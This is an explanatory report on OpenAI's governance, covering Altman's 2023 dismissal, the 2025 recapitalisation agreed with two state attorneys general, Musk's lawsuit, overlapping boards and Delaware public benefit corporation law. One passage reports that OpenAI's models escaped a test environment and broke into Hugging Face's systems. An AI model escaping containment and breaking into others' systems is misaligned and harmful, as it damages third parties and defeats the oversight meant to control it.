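Four directors voted to remove Altman, and several of those involved explained why under oath in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for directors, according to RTÉ. In a deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley cited complaints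 from senior managers, lies and resistance to oversight, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Altman blamed misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board.

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman; he was to keep his job but quit within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard only a few minutes before Altman did, although Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion. OpenAI (2023) said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

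Over the weekend the investors tried to get Altman back. They had no board seats or votes, so they could only negotiate. Their agreements apparently did not even contain a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named person leaves (Mathews, 2023, *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*). The talks broke down on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory of their own.

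By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023), though the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The threat was credible because Microsoft had, the signatories wrote, "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (SBS, *OpenAI is in crisis*). Sutskever also signed, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

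The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If current staff had sold all $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal had been in its final stages and was now in doubt. Nobody can say how many people signed for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, since for most of them these were all reasons to sign.

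According to the letter, when OpenAI's executives urged the directors to resign, the directors answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The board could defend this position because the Charter committed OpenAI to benefiting humanity and not to its own survival, though it would be an absurd position for an ordinary board. But destroying OpenAI would have led to the outcome its founders had set out to prevent. The staff would have gone on building AI at Microsoft, a company run for its shareholders, with no nonprofit above them.

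Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The directors could legally have refused, because even without Sutskever the other three were a majority of the four still in office. Instead Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman conceded his own board seat for the time being and accepted an outside investigation. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon back on track at the same valuation.

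### What the outside review found

The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board expressed full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board and elected three more directors.

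Readers have to take much of this on trust because OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The committee that summarised the report also answered to a board created by the deal for Altman's return. But the central finding agrees with what the dismissed directors have said. Toner wrote in November 2023 that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

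Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. Outside directors do not run safety tests. They learn the results from the people who do, largely through the chief executive, and they cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what they hear. McCauley made this connection at the trial, where she described growing doubts that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. He thought no board could accept that, even if the model proved harmless. So the directors may have been acting for the sake of safety even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind.

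### What the board's power was worth

The legal structure worked as intended. Four directors dismissed Sam Altman, one of the industry's most prominent chief executives, although together they lacked a majority stake and three of them had no stake at all. Investors who had supplied more than $10 billion had no legal means of stopping them.

But an AI developer consists mostly of skilled people and computing power, and the directors could not guarantee that OpenAI would keep either. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that investors could refuse to put in more money and that Microsoft could withhold the computing power OpenAI's models ran on. Mathews quotes her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who argued that by depending on a single company for most of its cash and computing, OpenAI had in effect handed that company control. Kahn wrote that if the board resigned and asked Altman back, it would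 prove that the structure had failed.

Kahn gives Microsoft a little too much credit. Its documented pressure was an offer of jobs, which works only on people who want to leave. Most of the pressure came from employees, and the 2019 design had helped create it. OpenAI gave employees startup-like stakes to recruit them, which gave almost all of them a reason to side against a board that put those stakes at risk. A pure nonprofit would have had no stock for its staff to sell and no $86 billion valuation for them to protect. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in cashing in.

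None of this shows that shareholder control would have been better. The investors also wanted Altman back, and a board they had elected would probably have kept him whether or not the complaints about him were true. Staff at an ordinary company can also threaten to quit over a dismissal. The episode also does not show how a nonprofit board would fare if it tried to hold back a dangerous model. According to WilmerHale, no such model was at issue, and employees who backed a popular boss against an unexplained charge might have acted differently if the directors had shown them evidence of a serious danger.

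### Did the design fail, or the directors?

On a more charitable reading of the design, the directors simply handled the dismissal badly. The Economist called it "amateurish", and WilmerHale's findings support the description. The directors had described "a deliberative review process", but they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

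The directors also never made their case to the people they needed. Murati had serious complaints of her own about Altman. She later testified that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet within two days of taking over, she was pressing for his return. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. If the directors could not persuade the two people they had appointed to run the company, they had little hope of persuading the other employees. A better-prepared board might have lined up a permanent successor, briefed Microsoft, shown senior staff what Sutskever had collected and waited for the share sale to close. On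 this reading, the firing failed because of how the four directors handled it, and nonprofit control might have worked under more capable ones.

This is probably right about the size of the revolt. Ninety-seven per cent is extraordinarily high, and a few documented examples of dishonesty would surely have reduced it. But the directors had some reason for secrecy, because if Altman had learned of their plans he could have rallied investors and staff before the vote, much as he did afterwards. Even with better preparation, OpenAI would still have relied on Microsoft's computers, and employees would still have had a financial stake in the company. A board of this kind has to persuade people as well as hold legal control, which is hard for a handful of part-time directors facing a founder whom the staff see every day.

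The changes that OpenAI announced in March 2024 did little to solve this problem. The company adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and a board committee on the mission. These could help directors learn about trouble sooner, but would not make it easier for them to act against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

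The new board owed the same legal duty to the mission as the old one, but hardly anyone could have taken it to court for neglecting that duty. Investors had signed away any claim that profit should come first, and the public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit, generally cannot sue. Aprill and colleagues thought that the departed directors might be able to sue but would be unlikely to do so. Enforcement was therefore left mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business. Aprill and colleagues doubted that either office had the budget to be effective. They wrote in January 2024, before OpenAI sought to change its structure again and needed both offices to raise no objection.

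## OpenAI's restructuring under state supervision

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder, hire its own staff and give money to health care, education and science. Much as in 2019, OpenAI wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise capital.

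An ordinary company could make such a change by a vote of its directors and shareholders. OpenAI also had to satisfy two elected officials, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity's assets stay bound to its stated purpose, even when it sells them. For example, a nonprofit hospital that sells itself to a commercial chain must get a fair price and spend the money on charitable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue if its directors sell too cheaply, so state law relies mainly on the attorney general to enforce these duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's law on charitable trusts gave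 Attorney General Bonta similar authority, because it also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there.

Part of the dispute was over how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up control of a very valuable company and a claim on its future profits. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to help work out what those were worth.

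The harder question was whether the nonprofit could sell its control at any price. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent to both officials in April 2025, argued that it could not. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which the signatories pointed out is different from building AGI. A nonprofit can pursue that purpose directly if it controls an AGI developer, but not if it only owns shares and makes grants to hospitals, however rich it is.

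Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, explains in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) that courts in both states may look beyond a charity's founding documents to decide what it promised. They could therefore consider Greg Brockman's statement on a 2019 podcast that OpenAI's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

Frazier also doubted that state attorneys general should decide such a question. He argued that they lack the money and political will to supervise large companies, and that different states may apply different rules. He would rather have Congress create a federal charter for frontier developers.

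### The bid, the letters and the reversal

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's intentions had come out. By January 2025 the press was reporting that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. That would have been 19% of the company at its latest valuation, or 9% at the valuation it was then seeking from new investors.

In February a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously refused within days. Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, and few people expected the directors to accept. But his offer was more than three times the reported $30 billion, which made it awkward for the board to give up control to OpenAI's own investors for the lower figure.

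The refusal also shows an advantage of nonprofit control. Twitter's directors had shareholders who stood to gain from a high price when Musk bid for the company, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors could reject a rich buyer because they considered him unsuitable. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to keep Musk out. A similar right became central to OpenAI's agreement with the two states.

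Opposition grew in April, when a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. According to Fortune, the signatories of the open letter warned that the plan would also strip the two attorneys general of their power to oversee the company. Attorneys general supervise charities, so if the charity lost control of the business, the state would lose most of its authority over the business too.

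On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general, while Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later, still defended the company's original intentions and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

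The critics wanted more than a right to choose directors. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would only have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, unless OpenAI wrote a primary duty to the mission into the company's charter. The revised plan also removed the caps on investors' profits. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed even a later version that offered the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Negotiations continued until October.

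### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and California signed their memorandum on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, on condition that OpenAI made very similar commitments to Delaware. The California agreement settled an investigation by Bonta's office, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

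Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and compared the result with the earlier arrangements. The table gives the main differences.

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and can block unsafe releases |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | No guarantee | On safety and security matters |
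| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| Control of AGI once it exists | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the commercial company's directors. It can also remove them, but the word "sole" does not apply to removal, which is consistent with other shareholders' limited power to dismiss directors. The Foundation holds these rights through a special class of shares, Class N. Paragraph 7 protects them by requiring the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself, issues more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that can vote to elect directors.

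Paragraph 8 deals with the duty that the critics had complained about in May. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' "pecuniary interests". OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's charter. A director who voted to launch a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would be breaking it.

The rule is narrower than the 2019 rule it replaced, which put the mission before profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the new rule for not clearly covering matters such as lobbying, where profit and the public interest may also conflict. A breach would also be hard to prove, since a director who wanted the revenue could usually argue that launching would benefit humanity.

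Paragraph 9 keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the nonprofit's board. The commercial company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards and can stop a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits.

The full extent of this power is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract with the committee or the resolution that the memorandum refers to, which the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The company's management still makes day-to-day decisions about releases, so the committee has to know about a problem before it can use its veto.

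The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the commercial board. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all the commercial board's meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as its directors, including anything they receive about safety.

Paragraph 14 required a second such director within a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named one, and the two bankers who joined in July sat on both boards. Then Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Christiano is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

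His appointment satisfies the commitment as Delaware's press release describes it, which requires only that at least two Foundation directors stay off the commercial board. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" refers to the directors in office when OpenAI signed, one of them should have left the commercial board, and appointing a newcomer would not be enough. But it could also refer to a director in office at the deadline. Bonta's office would have to decide whether the difference is worth pursuing.

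In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk that AI developers will irreversibly lose control of their systems in the very near term. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

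Under paragraph 13, the commercial company must give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are generous to a board that wants to investigate the company, though the Foundation has to ask for the help.

### The Foundation's stake and its votes

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the commercial company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI.

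The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If investors received newly issued shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake shrank to

26% × (852 − 122)/852 = 22.3%.

This estimate comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), which values the smaller stake at about $190 billion. Issuing shares to employees or selling existing shares as part of the round would change the result slightly.

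This dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes with its Class N shares regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns. With 5% of the equity, it could still choose the whole board. It would lose that right only by giving up the Class N shares or agreeing to change their terms.

The Foundation's stake does matter for removing directors, because other shareholders need a two-thirds vote to dismiss one. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes the dismissal with its original 26%, they need about 90% of the other votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%. Even then, they could remove only a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would name the replacements.

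Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Based on Matt Levine's estimate of the old caps on investors' profits, the nonprofit would have received at least $728 billion of a $1 trillion payout, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. The two arrangements are equal at a payout of about $368 billion, assuming that every investor would have reached the cap by then, and the new stake is better below that. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this could bring, so outsiders cannot fully compare the two arrangements.

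The stake and the warrant give the Foundation a financial reason to want rapid growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular could make the safety committee favour speed. The temptation is weaker than an investor's because the money would go to charity and not to the directors, but with $190 billion in a single company, the Foundation still has reason to care about the share price.

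### How the states can enforce the terms, and how the terms could change

California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no schedule of fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary power to sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties to the charity, and could use it if the directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

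State officials should at least receive more information than before. Members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers of the commercial company must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. As of September 2026, the first report was not yet due and had not been published.

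Paragraph 27 of California's memorandum requires written consent from both sides to end it. The memorandum has no separate procedure for amendments, so changing the text would presumably also require both sides to agree. A future attorney general who thought the terms too strict could agree to loosen or end them.

OpenAI could change some of the memorandum's arrangements without the state's consent. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the commercial company or a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. During that time the Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and decide whether to sue, but he has no automatic veto. A material change to the safety committee's authority also requires only advance notice, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares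 altogether.

The terms are therefore well protected against investors but much less so against the Foundation's own directors. To stop those directors from giving control away, a state would have to persuade a court that they were betraying the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing, when pressure to simplify them is likely to be strongest.

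### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. These claims reached a jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026 (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Altman replied that Musk wanted to hobble a competitor to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

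After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury also never reached the claim against Microsoft.

The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide the case herself. She accepted the verdict the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that would be difficult, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings, such as when a person knew enough to sue. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) said an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" in a higher court, so Musk would have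 to challenge the judge's own ruling.

The result spared OpenAI from unwinding the restructuring, but it did not establish that the restructuring was proper. The two attorneys general came closest to giving an official answer when they agreed, on certain conditions, not to object.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Many critics think the Foundation's control is only nominal, because the people who are supposed to supervise the commercial company also run it. In the summer of 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the commercial board, so they would have to dismiss themselves if the company went wrong. One of the nine was Altman, the company's chief executive.

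*Not For Private Gain* argues that the power to appoint and remove directors is worthless to the public if the directors are loyal mainly to the business, and that it would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* goes further, arguing that OpenAI had clearly operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit in control only formally.

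Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora and the banks that David Vélez and Robin Vince run are major customers. OpenAI promised that most of its commercial directors would be independent, but the commercial board itself decides who qualifies. Ellen Aprill, whose work on OpenAI's earlier structure is discussed above, told Stokel-Walker that the deal offers stronger protections than earlier proposals. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

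OpenAI says it used the same directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because the outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had struggled to find out what was happening in the company, and a board that met separately from the business might know even less. Parent companies often put their own people on the boards of their subsidiaries for the same reason. But the Foundation, unlike most parent companies, may sometimes have to stop its subsidiary from making money.

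A better reply is that, under paragraph 8, directors owe the same duty on both boards in safety matters, since neither board may consider shareholders' profits. They therefore face no conflicting legal duties when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Conflicts can arise when they decide what counts as a safety matter, because they could treat safety researchers' computing budget, or a campaign against a new AI law, as an ordinary business decision and weigh profit in it. OpenAI has not published its definition. The commercial company's own compliance officer provides part of the annual training meant to help directors keep their two roles separate.

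The best evidence that the control is real comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had held up others by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company. But Kolter did not say how long the delays were or what they cost. A company may readily accept a short delay and still fight one that would let a competitor overtake it.

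The committee may also be too small for its task. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Similar failures had occurred inside the company for weeks beforehand, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit that controls the company, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the commercial company as the part that "ensures safety".

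It is fair to call the Foundation's general power over the commercial board "nominal" while nearly all the same people sit on both boards. The word is too harsh for the safety committee, which has a legal veto and has delayed releases. Christiano's appointment helps, mostly by adding expertise, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors still sit on the commercial board, including every member of the safety committee except Kolter and Christiano. The Foundation could fix this without asking either state or any investor, by appointing enough directors of its own to outnumber those who serve on both boards.

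## What a public benefit corporation must do

The directors of OpenAI's commercial company have much the same legal duties as Anthropic's, no matter who chooses them, because both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). The form seems designed for the externality problem, since PBC directors must weigh harm to people who own no shares. Its effect depends on what happens to directors who weigh that harm badly.

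Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter has only eight sections, and most of the substantive rules are in sections 362, 365 and 367.

### The duty to balance

Under section 362, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost anything that does some good, or reduces some harm, for people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Section 365 requires the board to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

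The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. For an AI developer, the people affected could include a programmer who loses her job to a model and a patient who gets a new drug sooner because of it, and the directors have to decide how much each of them counts.

Judges will rarely second-guess how directors balance the interests involved. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if their balancing decision is "both informed and disinterested" and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule, under which the Chicago Cubs shareholder lost, but the legislature wrote this protection into the statute.

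Under Section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei can vote on launching a model even if the launch would make his stake more valuable. If directors without a conflict balance competing interests badly, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies may excuse directors from damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A PBC director with the usual exemption would therefore probably owe no damages for striking a poor balance, though a court could still order the company to change course.

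At least every two years, a PBC must also send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to set out the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. But the board picks the objectives and the standards. *AI Governance*, a guide from the investment firm Variant, points out that the company can keep the report private and no outside body has to review it.

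A charter can require publication, an outside certificate or more frequent reports. The yearly public report that OpenAI promised the California Attorney General goes beyond the statute. Anthropic now has public stockholders, so it could hardly keep its statements secret.

### Who can sue

Under Section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

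The two thresholds differ enormously at a very valuable company. OpenAI has not listed, and 2% of it would cost about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but few others could qualify without forming a large group. Anthropic's threshold would have been about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but since the listing it has been $2 million, or roughly 22,500 shares at the closing price of 20 November. The IPO therefore allowed thousands of investors to sue who could not have done so before.

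They would still have to meet the other conditions for suing on the company's behalf. For example, a plaintiff must have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so an opponent of a launch could not buy shares afterwards and sue over it.

Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless" in its May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general. The signatories, including Michael Dorff, a law professor who wrote a book on PBCs, said that no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission. Directors may still follow the duty without such cases, but a stockholder has little reason to pay for a suit to enforce it, since most of the benefit of winning would go to other people.

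### One model, two decisions

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. The board delays the release for six months to add safeguards. A competitor launches first, and Anthropic loses $10 billion in sales.

A pension fund that has owned $50 million of the stock for some time sues the directors. It owns enough to bring the case but will almost certainly lose, because the directors read the test results, discussed the lost sales and had nothing to gain personally from waiting, and a sensible person could have made the same choice.

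The fund would very probably lose against an ordinary company too, but an ordinary board would have to connect its caution to the shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners said they were protecting the site's public-service culture, but the judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence to put that culture ahead of the shareholders' financial interests.

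Anthropic's directors could admit that the delay would never pay for itself and still win. This is an advantage when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Now suppose the board launches the model at once, over the testers' objections, because the competitor is close behind. A hospital patient who reads about the tests wants a court to stop the launch. She cannot sue under the PBC statute. She owns no stock, and under section 365 the directors owe her no duty merely because the company's conduct affects her or because she would gain from its public benefit. If criminals later used the model to attack her hospital and she was harmed, she might be able to sue the company for her injuries. But she could bring that kind of claim against any company, and only after the harm had occurred.

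A campaign group that already owned $2 million of stock could sue to enforce the balance, but it would face the same lenient standard as the pension fund. The directors could say they had read the test results and weighed the danger against the lost sales and the good the model would do. To win, the group would probably need evidence that the directors had never looked at the results, that one of them had a personal interest in the launch, or that the danger was so obvious that no sensible person would have gone ahead.

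So the directors would probably win either way, whether they delayed the model or launched it. The form permits restraint but hardly compels it.

### The companies' stated purposes

A precise purpose clause might make the duty easier to enforce, because a judge could compare the decision with something definite. The developers have chosen very broad clauses. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's from charter documents that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* gives the purpose of xAI, which started as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation.

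| Company | Stated public benefit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" | 2021 |
| Anthropic | To do the same "for the long term benefit of humanity" | Later charters; the 2026 prospectus has nearly the same words |
| OpenAI Group | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Since October 2025 |
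| xAI | To create "a material positive impact on society and the environment" | March 2023 to May 2024 |

Anthropic's clause describes the company's own activity, building and maintaining AI. A board that wanted to stop building AI altogether might struggle to justify that decision under the clause, though it could argue that stopping was the responsible course. OpenAI's clause describes a result that someone else could bring about, so it is easier to reconcile with the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI. The memorandum requires the commercial company to publish that Charter as the principles it will follow.

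OpenAI's stated mission has become less explicit about safety. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* compares the nonprofit's tax filings. In the form for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The version it filed in late 2025 omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. *Not For Private Gain* quotes the commercial company's old operating agreement, which also referred to "safe artificial general intelligence".

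The missing word probably matters less than the rule in the new company's charter that safety decisions must be based only on the mission. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes only the usual three-way balance, so on paper OpenAI's directors appear to have the stricter duty when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The attorneys general can also put pressure on them through the Foundation, which no state official can do at Anthropic.

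### How a company gives up the status

A PBC can become an ordinary company by removing the public benefit from its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or stop being one. The legislature removed both requirements in 2020, and the current statute requires no special vote.

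Variant therefore describes the status as something stockholders can drop by a simple majority, but under Delaware's general rules the board must first propose the change. A company's charter can also set a stricter requirement. Unless Anthropic's does, its board could propose dropping the status and the founders could approve the change with their 50.1% of the vote. At OpenAI, the Foundation could veto such a change.

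xAI left so quietly that its own lawyer seems not to have noticed. Musk had incorporated the company in March 2023 with himself as the only director, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Under Nevada law, it had to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish the result. It gave up the status on 9 May 2024, 17 days before it announced that it had raised $6 billion. No public evidence links the two events, and the company did not explain the change.

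Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, found in Nevada's corporate records that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. Two of the nonprofit's staff signed Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised the findings. By then xAI had been an ordinary company for 15 months. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. According to a news summary on Dailymotion, xAI had never published the impact reports that experts expect from a public benefit corporation.

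Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, and a private company with a single director is an extreme case. But xAI did not need the consent of a foundation or trust to stop being a public benefit corporation, and it did so less than 15 months after becoming one, despite public promises about benefiting society.

### What legal permission is worth

Anthropic went public with few precedents. The Irish Times reported that it was set to become the most valuable company with PBC status, and expected it to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spent billions. The other listed PBCs are much smaller and include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after its IPO. Veeva's conversion suggests that public investors will tolerate PBC status, though perhaps partly because the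 law requires so little of companies that adopt it.

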